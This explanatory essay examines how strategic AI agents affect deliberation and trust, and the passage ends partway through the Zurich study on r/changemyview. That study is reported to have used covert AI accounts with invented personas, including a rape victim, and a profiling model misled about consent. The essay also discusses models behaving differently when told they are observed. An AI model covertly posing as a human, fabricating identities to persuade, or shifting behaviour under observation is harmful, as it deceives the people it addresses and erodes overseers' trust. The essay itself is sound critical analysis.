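# How strategic AI agents affect deliberation, trust and coordination among people

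## How people coordinate through reasons, trust and incentives

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes many steps towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Companies and private users now set such agents to win arguments, close sales and get computer code accepted, and the people they deal with often don't know they are dealing with an agent. How much this changes deliberation, trust and coordination depends on how people manage them among themselves, which social theorists were studying long before AI agents existed.

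Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, have a rotting fence between their gardens, and a new one costs £200. They can talk until both agree that the fence needs replacing and that half each is fair. Ana can pay the builder now and trust Ben to give her his £100 at the end of the month. Or they can bargain, with Ben offering £70, Ana threatening to plant a hedge instead, and the two settling on £85. Most real fences probably go up through some mixture of these, but each depends on something different. Agreement through talking depends on reasons that either of them could have rejected, trust depends on what Ana expects of Ben, and a bargained price depends on what each stands to gain, whatever they think of each other's reasons.

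### Agreement, haggling and concealed strategy

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) based a theory of society on the difference between agreeing and bargaining. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he calls action strategic when a person aims at success and treats other people's responses as something to influence. He calls it communicative when people coordinate by reaching an understanding that each accepts for reasons they could examine and reject. People who act communicatively still have their own goals. Ben wants a fence in both cases, but when he acts communicatively, he pursues it only if Ana can agree to the plan.

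According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, talk can bind people because a speaker implicitly guarantees that they can give good reasons for what they say if the hearer asks, and the hearer is free to say yes or no. The guarantee covers three validity claims, namely that the statement is true, appropriate and sincerely meant. Suppose Ben tells Ana, "The fence is rotting, so we should split the cost of a new one." Ana can dispute that the statement is true, because only one post is soft. She can dispute that it is appropriate, because the deeds make Ben responsible for maintaining that boundary. Or she can dispute that he is sincere, because he has never cared about rot and just wants the garden to look smart when he sells the house in spring. If she accepts the statement, she accepts all three claims.

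The three claims are an adequate checklist of what can go wrong with a message, though critics doubt that the list is complete. Dorschel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas cites, points out that a hearer may also reject a remark for its volume or style.

In *Interpreting Text and Image*, Legewie distinguishes open from concealed strategic action. Threatening someone or offering a reward is open, while pretending to seek an understanding when pursuing something else is concealed. Haggling over the fence is open because Ana knows that Ben's £70 is an opening bid and treats it as one. Markets depend on open strategic action, which need not deceive anyone. Habermas's own worry about markets and administrations, which he calls the system, was instead colonisation, the spread of money and power into areas of life that depend on communication. Strategic action need not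 be selfish either, as many of his critics have insisted. An agent that raises money for a children's hospital by writing whatever brings in donations is acting strategically.

Fuchs objects in *Reason and Communication* that a threat is communication too. A death threat posted online conveys a meaning, and the victim may reply that the police have the threat. The objection seems right about the ordinary word "communication", but Habermas's term is narrower, and threatening people differs from convincing them whatever the two are called.

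Concealed strategic action is the kind that matters most for AI agents. Suppose Ben has promised the job to a friend who knows about building, and brings the friend round to look at the fence. The friend checks the posts and says the fence could fall on a child. The warning persuades Ana only because she thinks it is honest advice. If she knew about the job, she would get a second opinion. Habermas gives a milder example, in which a host tells a long story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving. The host also could not reveal this aim without defeating it.

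So this kind of strategy depends on other people's sincerity. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, makes the same point about lies, which are possible because all speakers rely on a presumption of truthfulness. If every builder in town were known to invent hazards, no warning would sell a fence, and an honest builder would have no way to warn people about a real hazard. Habermas adds that people who discover they have been deceived tend to become strategic themselves, which would spread the damage.

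A particular deception needs a hearer who expects sincerity, whether or not Habermas was right in his broader claim that all strategic use of language is parasitic on its use for reaching understanding. Most commentators think his argument for the broader claim fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly because he defined his terms in a way that assumed the conclusion. Joseph Heath has defended the conclusion by another route, while Uwe Steinhoff thinks the dependence runs the other way.

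### Trust as a bet on another person

People need trust when one of them has to act first. Ana pays the builder the full £200, and Ben is to give her £100 at the end of the month, so she risks losing that £100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats this kind of risk as part of the concept of trust. If Ben's payment were guaranteed, Ana would not need to trust him, and past a certain point, the more she monitors and constrains him, the less she trusts him. But trust requires more than relying on something that could fail. Ana relies on her alarm clock too, but she would only be disappointed if it broke, whereas Ben would betray her by keeping the money. Most philosophers therefore take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, though they disagree about what that factor is.

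The political scientist Russell Hardin grounded trust in self-interest. On his account, I trust you because you value our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, quotes his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". For example, Ben pays Ana because he wants her to keep feeding his cat every August.

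Serving people's interests in order to maintain a relationship with them does not necessarily make someone trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves most of their interests, yet they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. Annette Baier's alternative is to require goodwill, but people also trust strangers about whose goodwill they know nothing. Here, trust means making oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects it to take one's interests into account, whatever its motive.

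The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a long-time opponent of Habermas, argued in a 1968 book that trust reduces complexity for the person who trusts. Ben might lose his job, forget, move away or dispute the invoice, and Ana cannot look into every possibility before she rings the builder. Trusting him lets her set most of these possibilities aside and act as if he will keep his word. Without trust she would need contracts, deposits and a lot of time, and for a £200 fence she would probably give up.

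The American sociologist James Coleman put the decision as a bet. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he lets p stand for the chance that the other party keeps faith, and has a rational person place trust if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which is the same as requiring that p exceed loss ÷ (gain + loss). Say the new fence is worth £120 to Ana. If Ben pays, she has a £120 fence for £100, a gain of 20. If he does not, she has spent £200 on something worth £120, a loss of 80. She should go ahead if 20p is greater than 80(1 − p), so if 100p is greater than 80, so if p is above 0.8. At 0.7 she could expect to lose £10 on average. The threshold is high because one neighbour who keeps the money cancels the gains from four who pay.

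One objection to this rule is that it treats Ben as something to predict, like the weather. The philosopher Karen Jones makes much the same objection to what she calls risk-assessment views, which do not distinguish trust from mere reliance. But because the rule requires only a probability and two amounts, it can also cover dealings with a machine, for which "betrayal" may be the wrong word.

Several things might raise p above 0.8, most obviously repeated dealing. If Ben keeps the £100, he loses Ana's favours. If those are worth £30 a year to him, four years of them outweigh the money, but if he is moving away in spring, the favours he would lose are worth less than £100. Reputation extends the same logic to people Ana has never met, as long as the neighbours hear about a default and the person responsible goes on living there under their own name. Sanctions penalise default directly. Where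 there is no history, Ana may rely on a costly signal, an act that is harder or more expensive for people who lack the quality it signals.

Institutions such as courts and written contracts also raise p, since Ben knows that Ana can use them, and they reduce what Ana could lose. If a small-claims court would recover half of what Ben owes, her possible loss falls from 80 to 30. She can then go ahead at any p above 0.6, so she needs less trust in Ben as long as she trusts the court.

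Most of these supports assume a party who will still be around later and who cares about losing something. An AI agent may not fit that description. Its principal can run a thousand copies of it, or replace one that has gained a bad reputation. If Ben has an agent deal with Ana for him, the interest that might encapsulate hers is still Ben's, and it affects how the agent treats her only to the extent that his instructions reflect it.

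### Can an AI agent act strategically?

Habermas thought that people know from the inside whether they are trying to influence someone or to come to an understanding. A language model's answer to that question can't be trusted with much confidence, but part of the definition of strategic action can be checked from outside. For example, a chess program selects its moves by the replies they would allow, and one can say so without a theory of its mind. In the same functional sense, an AI agent acts strategically when its developers or its principal have set it up to achieve a goal that depends on other people's responses, and when its behavior varies with those responses in ways that serve the goal.

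Concealment can also be tested from outside, by asking whether the message would still work if the recipient knew who sent it and why. Ben's offer of £70 would still work, but the friend's warning about the fence would not. The test is imperfect, since someone who dislikes machines may dismiss a sound argument on learning that an AI agent wrote it. But it can be applied even when the sender is unaware of the deception. People can also deceive without knowing it. Legewie's category of concealed strategic action includes a person who unknowingly manipulates a partner with seemingly the best of intentions.

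Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, applied the functional reading in an experiment. They ran 100 debates, in each of which four copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, argued for ten rounds about whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The debates differed only in a notice about who was watching, and they used each of five notices in 20 debates. They measured how much the variety of words (the number of different words divided by the total) rose from the first round to the last, and how long the messages were.

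| Notice to the models | Average rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| Observation and evaluation, no institution named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is observing, no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are the audience, but do not monitor | 17.7% | 1,239 |

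Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this pattern functional strategic action, in which the models adjusted their register to the expected reception but kept their arguments much the same. The models' messages tended to use numbered lists and bold headings under strict observation, and read more like flowing prose without it.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The five averages for word variety differ overall by more than chance would readily explain (p = .031, where p is now the usual measure of statistical significance). But after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between strict observation and the passive audience. The difference between watched and unwatched settings, the comparison of most interest, was not significant. The effect on length is statistically solid but tiny, at 31 to 41 extra characters, or about 3%. The paper describes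 the automated-auditor notice inconsistently, in one passage as a reworded version of an unmonitored setting and in another as full monitoring by an AI system, so it is hard to conclude much from it about whether models respond differently to human and machine observers.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report running four of the notices twice, with averages that differ by no more than half a percentage point between runs. With 20 debates per notice and the reported spread in results, gaps of one or two points would be more typical, so the match is less reassuring than it looks.

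A bigger problem is that the models had nothing to win. Strategic action aims at success, and a wider vocabulary would not have helped the models reach any goal in these debates. The experiment shows that a model writes somewhat differently when its instructions differ, which hardly anyone disputes. A test for strategy should give an agent a goal, change whom it faces, and check whether its behavior shifts in a way that brings it closer to that goal.

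Monti argues from discourse ethics, the moral theory Habermas built on communicative action, that language models cannot raise validity claims. Speakers need some relation to the world to claim truth, social relations with the hearer to claim rightness, and inner states that their conduct could bear out to claim sincerity. In Monti's view, language models have none of these and produce text derived from other people's claims. They also cannot revise the norms they operate under. If developers ban a word, for example, a chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban. Monti therefore calls them linguistic machines, which give communicative performances without being communicative agents.

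Some of this fits a chatbot better than an AI agent. An agent that runs code and reports a crash has at least a causal link to what it reports. Habermas held that speakers make their sincerity credible by acting consistently with what they have said, and an outsider can check whether an agent's later actions match what it said. Monti could reply that consistency is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker has something to be sincere about. If asked, a current model can also write a decent critique of its own rules, but the critique doesn't change them.

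The machines can still be harmful even if they are not communicative agents. Monti thinks that they influence how people interpret their own needs and values, without reciprocity and under the control of people outside the conversation. If an agent sends Ana the sentence about the rotting fence, she can inspect the posts and read the deeds, but she has to ask about Ben to find out whether the proposal is sincere.

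Fenoglio (2026) takes a more deflationary view in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that people project agency onto the machine. On this account, making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no increase in capability puts a system in that position. Only humans judge whether an output is correct, and only they answer for it. It would follow that an "agentic" system is a way for humans to act indirectly, so if Ben's agent promises Ana £100, either Ben has promised it or nobody has.

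There is less disagreement about responsibility here than the vocabulary suggests, because one can call an agent's conduct strategic and still hold its principal responsible. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo themselves trace the behaviour they measured to human choices about training and deployment, and want the people who made those choices held to account.

The deflationary view has more trouble with tactics that no human chose. A principal may ask only for a result, and the agent may use flattery or pressure to get it. Knowing who is responsible does not help anyone predict such tactics, and predicting them seems to require the functional description. The view also has trouble with exchanges between agents. Fenoglio leaves it to human receivers to judge what counts as correct, but two agents may settle a price and the money may change hands before any human reads their exchange. Fenoglio leaves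 open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing of their own. Until they do, Ana's claim is against Ben, provided she can find out that the agent was his.

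## How one way of coordinating can displace another

Agreement, trust and bargaining usually exist side by side. Ana and Ben can bargain about a fence and still leave each other their house keys. But sometimes one replaces another for a particular task, as when villagers who took turns clearing the snow start paying a contractor. The change may simply save them work, or they may also lose the habit of settling things together. Habermas had a theory about when such a change does harm, and several recent arguments about AI build on it or resemble it.

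### Money and power in place of agreement

Habermas begins with the lifeworld, the shared background of meanings, norms and ties that people renew by talking to each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes it as know-how that people absorb from family, school, religion and civil society, and mostly use without discussing it until something goes wrong. If Ben breaks a promise, Ana asks him for a reason or an apology, and his answer either repairs the norm or gives them grounds to change it. People also use this kind of talk to pass on knowledge, hold groups together and raise children who can answer for their actions.

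Reaching agreement through discussion takes time. In the encyclopedia's example, neighbours on a rural road talk about the snow and agree to take turns clearing it, while a rich recluse pays a snowplough to clear the road as far as his own driveway. He could also ring the mayor and hint that he might withhold a campaign donation. His methods are quicker, and no town could discuss every road and every purchase. Modern societies therefore leave much of their coordination to markets and administrations, together called "the system". A shopper doesn't have to convince the baker that she deserves a loaf. A benefits official checks whether a claimant qualifies without debating whether the law is good.

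Money and power thus substitute for agreement, because people who coordinate through them no longer have to accept or reject each other's reasons. Habermas, in *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the last part of his 1981 book, argues that the substitution does damage only where a function "cannot be painlessly transferred" to markets and administrations. People can sometimes transfer the production of food and clothing without harm, but not the work of passing on a culture, holding a group together or bringing up children.

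A loaf feeds people whatever the baker's motive was. But if Ana pays Ben £20 to apologise, she does not get much of an apology, because she wanted him to mean it. She could also pay him to say that the fence is rotting, but the payment would give him no reason to believe it.

Habermas argues that money and power spread into areas where they do damage because economies and governments shift their own crises onto households and citizens. For example, a firm might survive a slump by getting its staff to work evenings, which leads them to give up coaching the youth football team. The firm has saved itself by using up something it did not produce. Habermas calls the large-scale version colonisation, and expects it to leave people alienated, with weaker ties and less sense of responsibility. Markets can suffer too, because they depend on norms of fair dealing that trading does not create. According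 to the encyclopedia, anyone with an alternative would stop taking part if competition became so unrestrained that even the rules against exploiting secret information lapsed.

Habermas did not think colonisation was inevitable, and he called for research into where it happens and where people resist it. He noted, for example, that family life had become more egalitarian and more open to discussion even as markets and bureaucracies grew around it.

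### Where the division is too clean

The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in *What's Critical about Critical Theory?* (1985) that family life does not fit on one side of Habermas's line. Bringing up a child means teaching it to talk and also feeding it. Money and power have long shaped family life as well, since a husband who controls the wages can end an argument without giving a reason. Keeping money out of child-rearing to protect the lifeworld may also protect an arrangement in which mothers do the work unpaid.

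Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's English translator, made the matching objection about offices and firms in *Complexity and Democracy* (1985). Officials interpret rules, ask each other for favours and work around problems by talking. Workers who "work to rule" in protest can nearly halt an organisation by doing exactly what the regulations require, which suggests how much ordinary work depends on talk. In *The Critique of Power*, the social philosopher Honneth finds a competing model in Habermas's own writings, in which groups struggle over how to interpret norms and over who holds power. He thinks Habermas let the two-part model of system and lifeworld displace it.

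Habermas granted in reply that businesses and government offices are full of communicative action. But he held that their members engage in it with a reservation, because they know they can fall back on formal rules. A manager, for example, may listen to everyone and then simply decide. On this reading, offices differ from other settings in what happens when talking fails.

This reply seems to answer McCarthy better than it answers Fraser, because the husband who earns the wages can also simply decide. Fraser's objection shows that the label "family" or "market" does not settle what a particular conversation was doing for people, so one has to ask in each case. It also shows that replacing talk with money or rules can help people who were losing out in the conversation.

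Joseph Heath's *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001) challenges Habermas's picture of the strategic actor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heath and several other critics argue that people who act strategically can cooperate stably. The neighbours on the snowy road could keep up their rota for years merely because each expects the others to stop if he does, even if none of them cares whether it is fair. If these critics are right, a group can switch from reasons to incentives and keep cooperating.

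Heath also argues that incentives alone cannot settle which of several stable arrangements a group adopts. Neighbours might take turns clearing the road, always leave it to whoever needs it most, or not clear it at all, and any of these may be stable. Each neighbour can work out from self-interest how to respond to an existing arrangement, but the group needs shared norms or a conversation to choose one. A community could therefore rely on incentives for a long time and discover only when circumstances changed that it had lost the means to choose a new arrangement.

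*The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (Mansbridge et al., 2010) argues that people should state their own interests when they deliberate, as long as nobody uses threats and everyone accepts fairness as a limit on pursuing those interests. Suppose a nurse who lives on the road has to leave at five in the morning, and a retired neighbour has a bad back but owns a tractor. If both talk only about the common good, they may agree on a rota that suits neither of them. If they say what they need, he can plough early and she can collect his prescriptions.

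An AI agent can therefore press its principal's interests without harming deliberation, as long as it does so openly, as a trade union negotiator does.

### The fine at the day-care centre

Economists have studied a related process called "crowding out", in which an added incentive weakens people's existing reasons for doing something. In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract did not specify a consequence for lateness.

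For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four never had a fine. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

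| Weeks | Fine at the six centres | Late pickups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, four centres without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | None yet | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | 10 shekels | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | 10 shekels | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | Cancelled | 18.7 | 8.3 |

These are averages per centre. Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after the fine ended, while it hardly changed at the centres without a fine.

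A little arithmetic shows how a penalty can have this effect. Let m be what a parent would pay to avoid the guilt of being late, or the risk of some unknown punishment, and let f be the fine. If the fine reduces m to a lower value m′, being late becomes cheaper overall when

m′ + f < m

so when m falls by more than the fine. Say m was 25 shekels and falls to 5. Being late used to cost the parent 25 and now costs 15, and if the extra time is worth 20 to her, she stops hurrying. After the fine ends, being late costs her only 5, unless the guilt or the fear comes back.

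Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations of why m might fall. The first is that the parents may have been perfectly selfish and learned from the fine how the owner would treat lateness. Before the fine, they could imagine a centre expelling a child whose parents were late too often. Once it was introduced, they learned that the owner was mild and that a small payment was the worst they had to expect, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

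The other explanation is that parents followed different norms before and after the fine was introduced. At first they may have seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous, and felt that they shouldn't take advantage of her. After the fine they may have seen her as selling a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. Gneezy and Rustichini need a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high. They concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

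The study is therefore weaker evidence that money destroys moral motives than its fame suggests, since parents without any moral motives might have behaved the same way. But on both accounts, the fine changed how parents understood their situation, and cancelling it did not reverse the change.

Other evidence on crowding out is mixed. In an experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, people who were paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who were not paid per answer. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives* (2024) reports that students who received small payments for collecting charitable donations brought in less than students who received nothing. But in online surveys, people who imagine themselves as the day-care parents say they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they return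 to their earlier answers once the fine ends.

Studies also disagree about what happens after an incentive is removed. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) describes eight laboratory experiments in which people playing employers offered wages and people playing workers chose how much effort to give in return. Incentive contracts reduced voluntary effort even after the experimenters had abolished them. Most of the drop came from employers offering lower wages, and workers still rewarded good wages much as before. By contrast, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions about conservation. Payments increased conservation, and after they ended, conservation was on average no lower than it would have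 been without them. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over well to real payment schemes.

So crowding out is possible but far from automatic. By analogy, forum members who discover AI agents among them might stop assuming good faith in strangers, and not start again after the agents leave. This is only an analogy, and it needs its own evidence.

### Four kinds of institutional change

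Political scientists use "institution" to mean a set of rules and expectations, written or unwritten, that people in some area of life follow. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen set out to explain how institutions change greatly without revolution or collapse. James Mahoney and Thelen developed the idea in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), which distinguishes four kinds of such change.

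| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | A town disbands its volunteer fire brigade and hires professionals |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones, which stay in force | A government adds tax breaks for private pensions to the state pension |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but changed circumstances alter their effect | Inflation halves the value of a minimum wage that the law fixes in dollars |
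| Conversion | People turn the old rules to a new purpose | American courts used a law against business monopolies, the Sherman Act, against trade unions |

Drift is the easiest of these to overlook because it happens without anyone deciding anything. Suppose a town council promises to answer every letter from the public. The promise is manageable when a letter takes an hour to write, but keeping it would overwhelm the council once an AI agent can send ten thousand overnight. If the council then replaces letters with interviews of a random sample of residents, that is displacement, whereas adding the interviews while still taking letters is layering.

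One kind can also turn into another. A layer may draw so many people away from the older institution that it displaces it, as a private pension scheme might if most voters came to rely on it and stopped defending the public one. The distinction still matters for repairing the damage. People can restore a rule that someone abolished, but drift leaves the rule in place, so there is nothing to restore. The council would need a new rule, perhaps a limit on letters per resident.

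### What AI might displace

Theorists who apply Habermas to AI mostly use the colonisation thesis. Fuchs lists AI-generated communication, targeted advertising and algorithmic reputation systems among the reasons why the thesis still matters. Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds* that chatbots do not support communicative action and should be used only for instrumental tasks. In their view, people's use of chatbots for more and more activities leaves less room for communicative action, and chatbots also distort conversation by giving an illusion of it.

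The argument about room depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle would probably otherwise have searched the web, not talked to a neighbour. The argument about illusion seems stronger, but it doesn't fit well with colonisation by money, because money lets people avoid exchanging reasons, whereas an AI agent can produce reasons in any quantity.

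Habermas described another kind of damage that may fit AI agents better. He thought the authorities in the bureaucratic socialist states of his time had faked public communication more than they had replaced it, through political activity that looked like participation but was really administration. He called this the "shamming of communicative relations". An AI agent that hides its aim behind friendly reasons is more like this than like a price. It is also harder to notice, because everyone can see when a price has replaced a conversation, but a sham conversation still looks like a real one.

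Law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a much broader claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Their claim covers face recognition and automated content moderation as well as language models, and they argue that these systems do harm even when used as designed.

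They describe three ways this happens. AI erodes expertise, because staff who hand their tasks to a machine lose the skill, or never acquire it, and then struggle to repair the machine's mistakes. Automating decisions removes the points in a hierarchy at which someone could stop, object and force a rethink. AI also isolates people, because those who deal mostly with machines get less practice in putting up with each other, which every institution requires.

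Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in 2026 by asking "relative to what?" In the abstract of his reply, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that they seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. Real universities and newspapers often fall well short of free inquiry and fearless reporting. Perlman also points out that many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help.

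Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". But they list the promotion of human flourishing among the features that institutions share, which makes it easy to forget the institutions that promote something else. Perlman's objection seems right, but it does not show that AI is harmless, since AI could make a bad court worse.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the legal journal Jotwell, finds the question "compared to what?" somewhat beside the point. In his reading, Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. Horwitz also doubts that AI started the decline. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its opinion pages and the publisher gave way, which he takes as a sign that respect for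 roles and hierarchy was already fading. He compares AI to an accelerant on a house already on fire. If he is right, a decline that follows the arrival of AI agents may have begun before them, so one has to look at the earlier trend.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people choose and vote, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. A government needs taxes from workers, and it relies on soldiers who can refuse to shoot and officials who can delay its orders. If AI can do all these jobs, people lose that leverage, even if no AI system is hostile and each replacement looks sensible. States funded by oil give some idea of the result, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. People's loss of influence in one area can also speed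 up its loss in another, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

Being needed has often done people little good, and it is not always necessary for good treatment. Slave economies depended entirely on the people they enslaved, while many states care for severely disabled people whose labour they do not need, because law and morality demand it. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that participation is one support for good treatment. The worry is that law and morality may be easier to change once the people they protect have lost their leverage.

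The argument concerns whole societies over many years, so no single episode could confirm it, but the mechanism can appear on a small scale. For example, the owner of an online forum has to care about members' threats to leave only as long as the forum needs them to write posts.

### How to tell whether something was displaced

Showing that AI agents have damaged deliberation requires a way to measure it. The standard tool is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) for parliamentary debates. Coders read each speech and score, among other things, how fully the speaker justifies a demand, whether they appeal to the common good, how respectfully they treat other groups and counterarguments, and whether they propose a compromise. For justification, a demand with no reasons scores zero, and one with two or more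 complete reasons scores three, the maximum.

Critics objected that judging deliberation by its rationality and civility rewards people who talk like parliamentarians. Researchers now often distinguish Type I deliberation, which covers those two qualities, from Type II, which also counts storytelling, humour and emotion. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 64,223 German comments about climate change on X, and found that such models can reliably detect even the subtler Type II features. Public figures were more civil and rational. Other users were ruder, but they joked more and replied to each other more, so which group deliberated better depends on whether one applies the Type I or the Type II standard.

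Scores like these are based only on the text, so an AI agent that argues politely, gives three reasons and mentions the common good will score very well, whatever its goal. A forum full of such agents could score higher than any forum measured so far.

Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri's Deliberative Reason Index avoids part of this problem by surveying the participants. For every pair of people, it compares how much they agree on the relevant considerations with how much they agree on policy. If two people share nearly all their considerations but want opposite policies, something other than those considerations may be influencing at least one of them. But a skilled manipulator might change someone's considerations and policy preferences together.

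No measure of talk is enough by itself, then, and for hiring or markets one needs other measures anyway, such as how well an application predicts performance or what price a buyer pays. Five questions help to establish what an agent changed in a particular case:

1. **What did people rely on before?** This means what they actually relied on, including its faults. A forum where nobody ever changed their mind did not lose its open-mindedness to a machine.
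2. **What did the agent pursue, and did others know?** An agent that bargains openly for its principal leaves others free to discount what it says. One that passes for a disinterested neighbour does not.
3. **What measurably stopped working?** Anger about an agent is evidence that people object to it. It takes something more, such as fewer replies or worse hiring decisions, to show that they can no longer do what they used to do.
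4. **What took its place?** People may have replaced the old practice, added to it or turned it to another use, or they may have kept it while it lost its effect. The substitute may also work better, at least for some of them.
5. **Did people notice, and did they repair it?** A community that spots an agent within a day and changes its rules has suffered a nuisance. If the deception comes to light only because the people behind it confess, others may be going on unnoticed.

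## Covert AI persuaders in a Reddit debate forum

Reddit is a website made up of many discussion forums, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. On one of them, r/changemyview, people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta", named after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics, to commenters who change their view.

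A delta can mark less than a full change of mind. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between full reversals, modifications, and mere concessions that someone made a good point. Deltas are also rare. *ARGUS* (2026) counts 11,643 among about a million comments from 2013 to 2015, roughly one for every 87.

Researchers like the forum because it records when people change their minds, which is usually hard to observe. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, used it to study which replies persuade. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) treats a change of view there as successful communicative action in Habermas's sense. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post (2025) that he had left most other social media because people there were so vicious, and then found this forum, which allowed any view and insisted on civility.

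### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview that posted arguments written by language models. They described the procedure in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A model first filtered out posts that called for knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

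- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the models writing the reply could use these guesses.
- **Community-aligned:** the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies. A judge model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

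A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the accounts had less autonomy than most AI agents. This check was meant to keep out harmful content, but it let through many made-up personal histories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, one account also argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

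In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a prompt the researchers planned to use, which allowed the models to "make up a persona" but forbade lying "about facts and real events". The researchers also misled their profiling model, telling it that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints that prompt.

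Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. Of these, 43% adopted an identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research reports. The AI accounts differed from human commenters on the forum mainly in being more adversarial and relying more on citations relative to experience.

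The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The study is therefore a fairly pure case of concealed strategic action, since, as they described it, it could work only if posters believed the accounts belonged to people.

### How much more persuasive than people?

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The draft covers a smaller set of posts and gives these rates:

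| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% |
| People, all direct replies | 2.7% |

The researchers concluded that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Its personalised replies did better than 99% of the members who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. They also did better than 98% of the experts in this group, who had each won at least 30 deltas before that year began.

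These figures come from a short draft that the researchers never published, and there are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that had since disappeared. This would inflate the result if posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, a little under three times the human rate. This cruder figure probably understates the effect, because posters who delete their posts rarely award deltas.

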